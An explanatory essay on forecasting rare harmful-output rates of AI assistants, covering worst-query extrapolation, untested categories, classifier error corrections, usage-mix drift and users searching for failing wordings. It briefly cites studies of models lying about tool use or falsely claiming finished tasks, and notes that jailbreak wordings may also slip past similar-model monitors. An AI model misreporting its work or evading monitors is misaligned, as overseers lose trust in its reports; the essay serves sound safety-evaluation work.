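The forecast for the worst of n queries is the score that, according to the line, a fraction 1/n of queries would reach.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A Claude model generated 100,000 queries per substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-query probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across these sizes, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

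The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the bell curve. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large misses were probably on tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

The probability of at least one harmful response in n queries, with one response per query, is closer to the total failure rate. For a specific harmful response, forecasts of this probability from 1,000 test queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 20. So even if the test mix perfectly matches deployment, extrapolation typically adds more error than knowing a dangerous category's share only to within a factor of ten.

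Each substance had its own query generator, so each forecast was in effect for a single narrow category. Jones and colleagues suggest matching test queries to real ones using data from past usage or a small beta test, but note that a beta test would not capture changes over time.

Suppose all the highest scores come from one category, and the forecast uses that category's share in the tests when its share in deployment is ρ times as large. High scores are then ρ times as common in deployment, so the worst of n real queries will look like the worst of ρn test queries. For example, doubling the category's share has the same effect on the worst score as doubling the number of queries.

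Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, prove a more general version. If high scores are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in testing, a developer can allow for the difference by forecasting for ρ times as many uses. This correction requires a limit on ρ, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test and deployment distributions does not provide. Schwarzer and Niekum show that however small the divergence is, the gap between the distributions' highest scores can be arbitrarily large in a big enough deployment. Their example adds a dangerous component with a share of 2/N, which appears about twice in N uses.

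Angell and colleagues predicted the worst risk on queries the model had not yet seen. From the failure probabilities of individual test queries, they estimated the fraction F(τ) of queries whose failure probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)^n

In one experiment, another language model reworded each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, keeping the meaning and without trying to trick the tested model into answering. The 7,725 rewrites were then split at random, with 30% for testing and 70% standing in for deployment. The predictions were accurate. The chance that all 25 rewrites of a given request landed in the deployment set was 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500, so almost certainly every request in that set also appeared in the tests with different wording. The experiment therefore supports predictions about new wordings of tested requests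 when each request is about as common in deployment as in testing.

The rewrites suggest that treating a category as uniform is risky, because rewording a request can greatly change its failure rate. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of 5 × 10⁻¹² of answering it harmfully, but 1.5 × 10⁻³ for a rewrite that asked for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender". For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45. These are the worst of 25 rewrites, so they exaggerate the typical difference, and nobody could check an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² by ordinary sampling. But if one wording in 25 fails with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³ and the others almost never do, the request's average failure rate depends almost entirely on how many people choose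 that wording. The sensitivity formula therefore applies to wordings within a request as well as to categories within a deployment.

Better sampling can remove much of the extrapolation error, but it doesn't reduce uncertainty about the deployment mix. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. The method draws random prompts, keeps the fraction that produced the most severe responses, generates similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions gives the probability of exceeding the target severity. For example, if the method keeps a tenth of the prompts at each of three stages and 30% of the last set exceeds the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁴.

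Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models produce extremely long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution based on how another language model represents words, and the estimates varied substantially when they changed that other model. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in use.

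### Categories that the tests miss

An extrapolation can also fail because the test set contains nothing from the dangerous category. If the category's share is w, a random use falls outside it with probability 1 − w. The chance that m independent uses all do is

(1 − w)^m ≈ e^(−mw)

For the imaginary assistant's agent tasks, with a share of 0.0001, this is 90% for 1,000 uses, 37% for 10,000 and 5% for 30,000.

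The dangerous case is a category that is missing from the tests but present in the deployment. For a deployment of N uses, Schwarzer and Niekum give its probability as

(1 − w)^m × [1 − (1 − w)^N]

With 900 random test queries and a deployment of 90,000, the sizes in one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, there is a 91% chance that the agent tasks are missed in testing and then turn up in deployment. This is more likely than not for any category with a share between about one in 130,000 and one in 1,300. Drawing a single query from the dangerous category in testing isn't enough either. The forecast line is fitted to the ten highest scores, so it describes that category's tail only if most of those ten come from it. For the agent tasks, that would take well over 100,000 random tests.

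Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of these forecasts into parts to see how a missed category affects them. The first part is a bias from the fitting method, which usually makes forecasts too high. On a tail with ξ = 0, extrapolating a hundredfold from the ten highest scores gives, on average, the worst score expected from a deployment 4.6 times the real size. Multiplying the dangerous share has the same effect as multiplying the deployment size, so this bias would on average offset a 4.6-fold underestimate of that share. They warn against relying on the bias because its size depends on the details of the fit and the shape of the tail.

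The second part comes from curvature, when the tail is not the straight line that the method assumes. It can push the forecast either way. The third part, called the occupancy term, appears when the tests miss a dangerous category that the deployment contains. It equals the gap between the highest score in that category and the highest score in the rest of the deployment, and it always makes the forecast too low. Replacing the straight line with a generalised Pareto curve may reduce the curvature error, but it does not change the occupancy term, because a curve fitted to chat scores, for example, contains no information about agent tasks.

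Two tasks were designed so that the test set would probably miss a rare kind of input that appears in deployment. In one, a small language model has to keep a password secret. About 0.32% of the prompts are attacks optimised against that model, and the rest come from milder families of tricks. This task has 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts. In the other, an agent has to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. It has 96 test layouts and 1,920 deployment layouts. If inputs are drawn independently at those rates, each task has an 82% chance that the rare kind is missing from the test set but present in deployment. The original models' forecasts were too low, as intended.

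When the researchers drew the password tests only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment prompts from the other families, the squared forecast error rose to about 4.5 times its previous value.

The evidence from real prompts is more mixed. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 WildChat prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. Choosing the worst size makes the method look worse than it usually is, and the result does not show that missed categories caused the errors. In another analysis, with 5,000 WildChat prompts in the test set and 50,000 in the deployment, the average forecast was too high for four of five scores.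 The researchers suspect that some of those scores have a ceiling that the straight-line forecast does not account for. Missed categories have been shown to make forecasts fail, but nobody has shown how often they do so in practice.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its tail is easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and it worked about as well when the tests and deployment had different mixes. On natural prompts, their first attempts made the models give unusable replies, but a gentler version of the training avoided this. The training needs examples of the rare kind of input, however, so the developer must already know that the category exists.

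Testing each known category separately ensures that none is missed by chance, but the developer must still estimate each one's share of use. For unknown categories, a random sample can only give an upper bound on their share. If 10,000 random uses contain nothing from some category, its share is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A category with that share and the agent tasks' failure rate would add 3 × 10⁻⁷ to the total, more than twice the imaginary assistant's entire failure rate.

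## Whether the shares of rare categories can be measured

When most of the total failure rate comes from one small category, the developer needs a good estimate of that category's share of traffic. People cannot read millions of conversations, so developers usually run a classifier, often another language model, over a traffic log and count how many uses it flags. A longer log reduces the sampling error in this count, but not the error from the classifier's mistakes.

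### False alarms in a rare category

A classifier's sensitivity is the fraction of uses in the category that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the fraction of all other uses that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the share that the developer observes:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978. It solves the equation for the true share:

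true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose the imaginary assistant's developer uses a classifier to find agent tasks, which make up 0.01% of uses. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for most purposes. In a million uses, it flags 90 of the 100 agent tasks and about 1,000 other uses. The observed share is 0.109%, about eleven times the true share, and only about one flag in twelve is correct. Using the observed share in the weighted sum would give a total failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, nearly nine times the true value.

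The correction recovers the true share if the developer knows both error rates exactly. But if the developer knows only that the false-positive rate is between 0.09% and 0.11%, the corrected share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.021%, and the total failure rate anywhere from 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. At 0.11% the formula gives a slightly negative share, which is impossible, so the false-positive rate must be a little lower. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the corrected share only to 0.0113%.

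Pinterest has the same problem when it estimates what fraction of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that missed cases can lower the estimate only by the fraction missed, while false alarms can inflate it by any factor if the category is rare enough. Under their formula, the classifier in the example would overstate every share below about 1% and understate every larger one.

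### How many human labels it takes

The developer can estimate the classifier's error rates by having people label a random subsample of the log. Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require labeling about 380,000 uses that are not agent tasks. That would only narrow the share of agent tasks to between 0 and 0.021%. Estimating the share to within a fifth of its value would take about 12 million labels.

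Corrections based on few labels can be nearly useless. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from those 32 people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one film dataset, where the false-positive rate was based on three labels, three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

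A newer method is prediction-powered inference, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the classifier. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) sets out the steps for estimating a share:

1. Run the classifier over the whole log and calculate the observed share.
2. Have people label a random subsample, and calculate how far the classifier's share is above theirs on the same items.
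3. Subtract this difference from the observed share.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For the agent tasks, however, both methods are worse than ignoring the classifier and counting the agent tasks in the random subsample. Counting has about a tenth of the variance of prediction-powered inference, because false alarms are ten times as common as agent tasks and make the difference in step 2 very noisy.

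A tuned version avoids this by giving the classifier less weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that this version reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the classifier's answers and the truth. The classifier in the example would save about 82% of the labels if agent tasks were half of all use, but only 7% if their share were 0.01%. Published tests on common categories can therefore overstate the savings for rare ones. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) needed 17% fewer labels than its strongest rival in a test on misinformation, but 55% of the headlines in that test were misinformation.

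The classifier is more useful for choosing what to label. Suppose people label 1,000 of the flagged uses and find 83 agent tasks. The agent tasks that the classifier catches then make up about 0.007% to 0.011% of all use. If people also label 30,000 unflagged uses and find no agent tasks, the ones it misses make up at most 0.01% of all use. The total share is therefore roughly 0.007% to 0.021%, from 31,000 labels. The first 1,000 labels are enough to show that the category is not negligible. Most of the rest are needed to show that it isn't much larger, and this upper limit matters more when a failure would be catastrophic.

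Pinterest samples in a similar way. Its system is more likely to select items with many views and high risk scores, then corrects for each item's chance of selection, as in an oversampled replay. For three policies, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations with the same number of labels. Favouring high scores too strongly can make the estimate less precise, because a few sampled items that had a tiny chance of selection then dominate it. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the fourth power of the score made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself.

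All these methods rely on human labels being correct, but a reviewer who mislabels one in 10,000 ordinary uses as agent tasks would double the apparent share of agent tasks. On Pinterest's expert-labelled test set for one policy, a majority vote of three reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, so the single reviewer's rate was at least 1.9%. The rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower, since a test set is likely to contain more borderline cases, but it would have to be hundreds of times lower to avoid distorting the estimated share.

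Error rates measured in one setting may also be wrong in another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one language model judge two other models' answers to the same biology questions. The judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. For the agent tasks, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11% would make the share seem to double if the developer kept using the old rate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that more labels from the old setting would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still assume that the error rates carry over. The developer should label a fresh sample from the log whose shares it wants to know.

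### OpenAI's figures for mental health emergencies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives some of the few public estimates for rare, high-stakes categories, covering ChatGPT use in a given week.

| Possible signs of | Share of active users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
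| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(For suicide, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect numbers like these, and that its estimates may change materially. It also says it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful fraction of the dangerous conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

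A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce the figure for psychosis and mania, one message in 10,000, even if no message contained signs of either. In the post, OpenAI doesn't give error rates or intervals, or say whether it corrected the figures for classifier errors, so readers can't tell how far off they might be. Self-harm also had a share of 0.05% in the WildChat data that Yu and colleagues used, which is mildly reassuring, though they counted harmful requests instead of signs of distress.

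A weighted sum of these figures also has to use the column with the same unit as the failure rate, either users or messages. The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages. The three rows overlap because one message can show several kinds of distress, so they would first have to be split into categories that don't overlap.

The post does not give a matching failure rate. The updated GPT-5 model complied with OpenAI's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying the remaining 9% by a share of 0.05% would give 45 poor responses per million messages. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were difficult, and says the error rates do not represent average traffic.

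### Use that is missing from the log

Even perfect labels describe only the traffic in the log. Williams and colleagues forecast ChatGPT's behaviour using only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. They say their estimates best represent the traffic that remained.

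The riskiest uses may be among those left out. Much agent work runs through Codex and the API, and people with something to hide have a reason to choose a temporary chat or refuse to share their data. Suppose a fraction e of all use is missing from the log, and a category is ρ times as common there as in the log. Then

true share = share in the log × (1 + e(ρ − 1))

If a fifth of use is missing from the log and agent tasks are ten times as common in that fifth as in the log, their true share is 2.8 times their share in the log. If they are a hundred times as common, it is nearly 21 times. A company probably knows the missing fraction, e, from its usage records, but it can only guess the ratio, ρ, without some data from the missing traffic, and a longer log of the same kind would not help.

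For fairly common failures in chat, using the wrong log seems to add only moderate error to forecasts. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with each of three GPT-5 models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI traffic. But both logs consist of ordinary chat, and the researchers say that public data would need separate validation for agents.

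### Categories that cannot be recognised from the input

To count a category in a log, the developer must be able to recognise it from the input alone. Tunctürk and colleagues sorted their chemicals by the number of hazard statements. They know this number for their test cases, but in a real log it is part of the answer that users are asking for. The researchers would therefore need a substitute that is visible in the request, and they suggest the size of the molecule.

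Defining a category by its outcome is worse. If the category is "conversations in which the model gives dangerous advice", its failure rate is 1 and its share is the total failure rate, so computing the weighted sum requires already knowing the quantity it is meant to estimate. The share measured from the old model's logs would also reflect that model's mistakes instead of the new one's.

The imaginary assistant's most dangerous category has part of this problem, because how long an agent task takes depends on the model as well as the request, and the text may not show whether anyone is supervising. A developer could instead define the category by the product the request came through or by what the agent has permission to change, both of which are known before the model starts.

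Some categories become recognisable only over several messages. OpenAI says in a later post that signs of risk can be subtle or scattered through conversations that otherwise look ordinary. A classifier that reads one message at a time will miss these cases, but the results of one that reads the whole conversation depend partly on the old model's replies, as they do with replay.

The developer can avoid the correction for classifier errors by defining the category as whatever the classifier flags. The developer then measures the category's share by counting flagged inputs, and its failure rate by testing the model on a random sample of them. But the failure rate becomes harder to measure, because only one flagged input in twelve is an agent task. Finding ten failures takes about 121,000 tests instead of 10,000. As with an oversampled replay, the tests will also rarely include the tenth of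 agent tasks that the classifier misses.

### A probability distribution or only a range

A probability distribution for a share is credible if people have labelled a random sample from the same log, including enough unflagged uses. The remaining uncertainty is then mostly sampling error, which the Bayesian methods handle well. The developer can repeatedly draw the observed share, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate from their posteriors and apply the correction to each draw.

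Without such labels, the developer has only a range, and it may be very wide. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if nothing is known about a classifier's accuracy, its answers are compatible with any true share from 0 to 100%. Asking several models, or one model several times, does not solve this, because they may all make the same mistakes. If the developer knows only that the sensitivity is at least a and the false-positive rate at most f, the limits are

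(observed share − f)/(1 − f) ≤ true share ≤ observed share/a

with a negative lower limit replaced by zero. For the agent tasks, suppose the sensitivity is at least 80% and the false-positive rate at most 0.11%. The true share is then between 0 and 0.14%. The upper limit is nearly 14 times the true share because, for all the developer knows, every flag could be correct.

A developer will often have good evidence for only part of a category's share. The 1,000 labels on flagged uses are enough to estimate a distribution for the agent tasks the classifier catches. The 30,000 labels on unflagged uses give little more than an upper limit on the agent tasks it misses, and the number outside the log is a judgement. Combining all three in one distribution would make that judgement look like a measurement, so a range is less misleading. If a fifth of use is missing from the log, and agent tasks there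 could be anywhere from absent to ten times as common as in the log, the labelled range of 0.007% to 0.021% widens to about 0.006% to 0.059%. With the failure rates held at their true values, the total failure rate is then between 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ and 6.2 × 10⁻⁷.

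## How far the mix moves after release

Labelling a log can show only the past mix. A bound on next year's failure rate also requires a limit on how much each category's share might grow. Shares drift as people's habits change, a new tool can create a category with no past share, and some users look for inputs that make the model fail.

### Forecasts from conversations two years old

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI ran the closest thing to a direct test of an outdated mix. They replayed WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when people were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Forecasts from these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. They were also less reliable at predicting which of two models would misbehave more. They were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

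Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models by adding GPT-5 and the older o3, and used a slightly different list of 19 misbehaviours. They report that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. This factor is larger than an average error of 2.44 because it covers nearly the whole spread of errors instead of the middle, so it is more useful to a developer who wants a bound.

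Sheahan and Carroll thought six of the 19 misbehaviours, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, were the most connected with agentic work. They say the errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest. This seems inconsistent with another figure in the same post, an average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, which include the six. An error factor can't be below 1, so the six can't have averaged more than about 4.5, and the factor of 37 must come from some other measure. Old chats are plausibly a poor guide to agentic failures, but this evidence doesn't justify multiplying a bound by 37.

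Even for these six, the real rates came from ChatGPT, where long agent tasks are much less common than in Codex. With 100,000 replies per model, the test could not measure rates much lower than one in 100,000.

Both studies also compare one whole body of traffic with another, so they don't isolate the effect of the shares. Let w_k and θ_k be the shares and failure rates in real use, and w′_k and θ′_k the same quantities for WildChat. The forecast error is then

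Σ w′_kθ′_k − Σ w_kθ_k = Σ (w′_k − w_k)θ_k + Σ w′_k(θ′_k − θ_k)

The first sum on the right is the effect of wrong shares, and the second is the effect of different inputs or test conditions within each category. The inputs certainly differed. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Researchers could separate the two effects by sorting both logs into the same categories and reweighting WildChat to the real shares. If the error shrank, the wrong shares caused part of it.

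Without that step, the effect of the mix can't be separated from that of everything else that changed over the two years. Together, these changes made the average error for common chat failures about 1.4 times as large. This is consistent with the replays of consecutive OpenAI logs, where the change in conversations changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5.

A wrong mix may matter less when the models being compared are very different. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models through invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order, although their prompts had little in common. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly be detecting common faults, such as complying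 too readily. If so, the agreement is only weak evidence about catastrophic failures.

### Gradual drift

Companies now publish enough usage data to show how quickly some shares change. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of messages up to July 2025. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* report some of the study's figures for individual topics. Anthropic (2026) compares Claude usage in November 2025 and February 2026 in the March edition of its Economic Index. The ChatGPT rows in the table cover about a year and the Claude rows three months.

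| Use | Earlier share | Later share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, not for work | 53% | over 70% | over 1.3 |
| ChatGPT, seeking information | 14% | 24% | 1.7 |
| ChatGPT, technical help | 12% | 5% | 0.4 |
| ChatGPT, images and other media | 2% | 7% | 3.5 |
| Claude, coursework | 19% | 12% | 0.6 |
| Claude, personal use | 35% | 42% | 1.2 |

The ratio is what matters for the total failure rate. Personal use of Claude and images in ChatGPT gained similar numbers of percentage points, seven and five, but the first grew by a fifth and the second more than tripled. (Rounding makes the second ratio uncertain. If 2% was really 1.5% or 2.5%, the ratio is nearer 5 or 3.)

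All these categories are large, so the table is a poor guide to the most a tiny category could grow. A category with 35% of use can't triple, but one with 0.01% can grow a thousandfold and still be only a tenth of the traffic. Anthropic also found that two kinds of automated work at least doubled their shares of its API traffic in the three months: sales outreach, and trading and market monitoring.

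If agent tasks' share of the imaginary assistant's uses doubled every three months, it would be 16 times as large after a year. The assistant's overall failure rate would rise nearly 13-fold, from 129 to about 1,630 failures per billion uses. The usage data doesn't establish whether such growth would continue for a year.

A falling share in a chat log can also be misleading. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude's consumer site and rose by 14% in the API. Anthropic attributes this to coding work moving into automated tools, where the model acts with less supervision. Someone watching only the chat log would wrongly conclude that coding was becoming less important. In a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic says that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.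 Outside indicators like this can help detect growth that doesn't appear in a company's chat log.

Sorting uses by topic hides some of this movement. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) reports that Claude decided more for itself in Claude Code than in chat, and that about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks, not from different tasks. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of messages, while a typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. If users move from one product to the other, "writing blog posts" keeps the same share of use, but its failure rate may change a great deal. A developer who puts supervised and unsupervised work in separate categories would see the move as a change in the mix.

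### Weekends and tax deadlines

Some changes in the mix reverse within days. Personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support and medical advice. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th.

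Short peaks barely affect a yearly total. If a category has eight times its ordinary share on two days of the year, its average share over the year rises by less than 4%. But a log from the week containing those days would show it at three times its ordinary share, and the developer might carry that error into every later estimate. The fall in Claude coursework shows the same problem. Anthropic took its February sample from a single week, when students in some countries were on winter break, so the school calendar explains part of the apparent trend.

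A bound should therefore state the period it covers. To bound the expected number of failures in a year, the developer needs the average mix over that year. To bound failures in the worst week, the developer needs the highest share that each dangerous category reaches in any week.

### New tools

When a company adds a tool, people start doing things that aren't in the old log. Multimedia messages in ChatGPT spiked in April 2025, just after OpenAI released a new image generator. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), their share reached 7.8% after another image release a year later, and was above 10% in Brazil and Colombia. A launch in a new country can also change the mix.

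There is no ratio to estimate for a new category, because its past share is zero. The developer can still work out how large a share would be a problem. Suppose the new category takes a share v, has a failure rate θ_new, and draws its traffic from the others in proportion to their size. The total becomes

T_new = (1 − v)T + vθ_new

The total failure rate T doubles when a new tool's share of use, v, reaches about T/θ_new, where θ_new is the tool's failure rate. For a tool that fails as often as the imaginary assistant's agent tasks, this is 1.29 × 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³, or about 0.013% of use, which many successful tools would pass in their first week.

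Nobody can forecast a share that precisely, so it makes more sense to control it. Suppose 3,000 tests of the new tool produce no failures, so its failure rate is below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. If the developer limits access to keep the tool under 0.01% of all use, then at that bound the tool adds at most 10⁻⁷ to the overall failure rate. For an assistant with ten million uses a week, that allows 1,000 uses of the new tool a week. The developer can raise the limit as tests and early use accumulate.

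But early users may not be typical. Anthropic describes a common pattern in which early adopters of a technology favour a few high-value uses, such as coding, and later adopters bring a much wider range of tasks. A failure rate measured during early use might therefore not hold as adoption grows.

Williams and colleagues mention that a change in privacy rules can also affect the log. If more people refuse to share their data, the recorded mix can change even though nobody uses the model differently.

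### Users who look for failures

Past traffic shares are also a poor guide when users respond to the failures themselves. Suppose someone wants instructions that the model is supposed to refuse. They try several kinds of request and repeat the kind that works, so their traffic ends up in the category where the model fails most often. If the next model no longer fails in that category but is weaker in another, they move to the weaker one, which may have had almost no traffic in the old log.

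After release, the shares in the deployment mix depend on the failure rates, but a weighted sum that uses the old shares treats the two as unrelated. A longer log of the old model would not help, because it would only show more precisely where the old model was weak.

Suppose a fraction a of all use comes from people who have found the worst category, and everyone else keeps to the old mix. Then

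T = (1 − a) Σ w_kθ_k + aθ_max

The worst category's failure rate is the right figure for the people searching, but it is right for the whole deployment only if their share of usage, a, is close to 1, which is implausible for a general assistant. With a = 0.0001 and the agent tasks' failure rate of 10⁻³, these users would raise the total failure rate by 10⁻⁷, or 78%.

But these users can also search for the worst wording within a category. In tests by Angell and colleagues, one rewrite raised a model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.45. If the same users found a wording that failed 45% of the time, they would add 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to the total, or about 350 times the previous total. So the useful maximum is the failure rate of the worst input that a determined person could find. Adversarial testing with a realistic budget can estimate that rate better than any average over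 a category.

The maximum also matters more when a single success is catastrophic. At a failure rate of 10⁻³, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. If attempts take little effort and nothing stops that person, the developer should assume the failure will happen, however small a share of use those attempts make up.

Something usually stops people who search for failures. Searching takes effort, many people give up, and companies monitor for abuse and ban accounts. Suppose each attempt in the worst category causes a failure with probability 10⁻³ and, whether or not it does, leads to a ban with probability 5%. An account then averages 20 attempts. If 1,000 such accounts appear in a year, they make 20,000 attempts and cause about 20 failures. The imaginary assistant, with 520 million uses a year, would have had about 67 failures anyway, so the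 total rises by 30%. Without bans, if each account made 1,000 attempts, there would be 1,000 extra failures, 15 times the usual number.

This reply is strong if a small number of accounts make most of the attempts. If a million people made one attempt each, there would also be 1,000 extra failures, and banning people afterwards would prevent none of them. A developer can measure how concentrated the attempts are by counting flagged attempts per account. Bans also don't help with dangerous categories whose users mean no harm. In OpenAI's figures, about 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These users need better replies from the model, and there are too many of them to treat as a few bad accounts.

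The calculation also assumes that success and detection are independent, which is optimistic. A wording that gets past the model's safeguards may well get past the monitor too, particularly if the monitor is a similar model. The user can then keep using the account for as long as they like. People can also open new accounts, so a ban makes further attempts harder but may not stop them.

Most users probably adapt in the opposite direction, towards what works. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was three to four points after controlling for the task and, in the fullest comparison, for the model and country. The data excluded people who had given up on Claude, so some of the gap may exist because successful users were more likely to stay. If users do learn what works,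 a forecast based on old usage shares would slightly overestimate the rate of ordinary errors, but this learning would not protect against the few users who want a catastrophic answer.

### Watching the mix after release

A developer can also keep measuring the mix and recalculate the bound when it changes. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, describe an early version of this for self-driving cars. They sort driving situations into categories, and every car in the fleet reports how often it meets each one. After n_k tests without a failure in category k, they estimate its failure rate as 1/(n_k + 2), the average under a uniform prior. The total is then

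T̂ = Σ w_k/(n_k + 2)

They multiply this by the frequency and severity of the emergency they are testing for, such as a burst tyre. The procedure then runs in a loop:

1. Add the fleet's new counts to the old ones and recalculate the shares.
2. Recalculate the risk with the new shares.
3. If it is above the permitted limit, run more tests in the categories whose shares have grown, until it is below the limit again.

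Haensel and colleagues also show that the most efficient way to distribute the tests from scratch is to make n_k + 2 proportional to the square root of the share. For the imaginary assistant, chat's share is 9,000 times that of agent tasks, but this rule would give chat only about 95 times as many tests.

A simulation with 200 categories tested the loop as the cars gradually moved from one city to another. The cars needed almost no extra tests in the first city, many during the move, and fewer again as the new mix settled. With a fixed supply of 200 extra tests on top of the initial 1.8 million, the estimated risk eventually rose above the limit. Adding tests whenever they were needed kept it below.

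The published numbers aren't quite consistent. With the stated frequency of burst tyres, the formula puts the risk about 650 times below the stated limit before any testing. The 1.8 million tests make sense only if the limit applies to the chance of failure once a tyre has burst. This doesn't affect the logic of the loop, but the simulation is better read as an illustration than as evidence about real cars.

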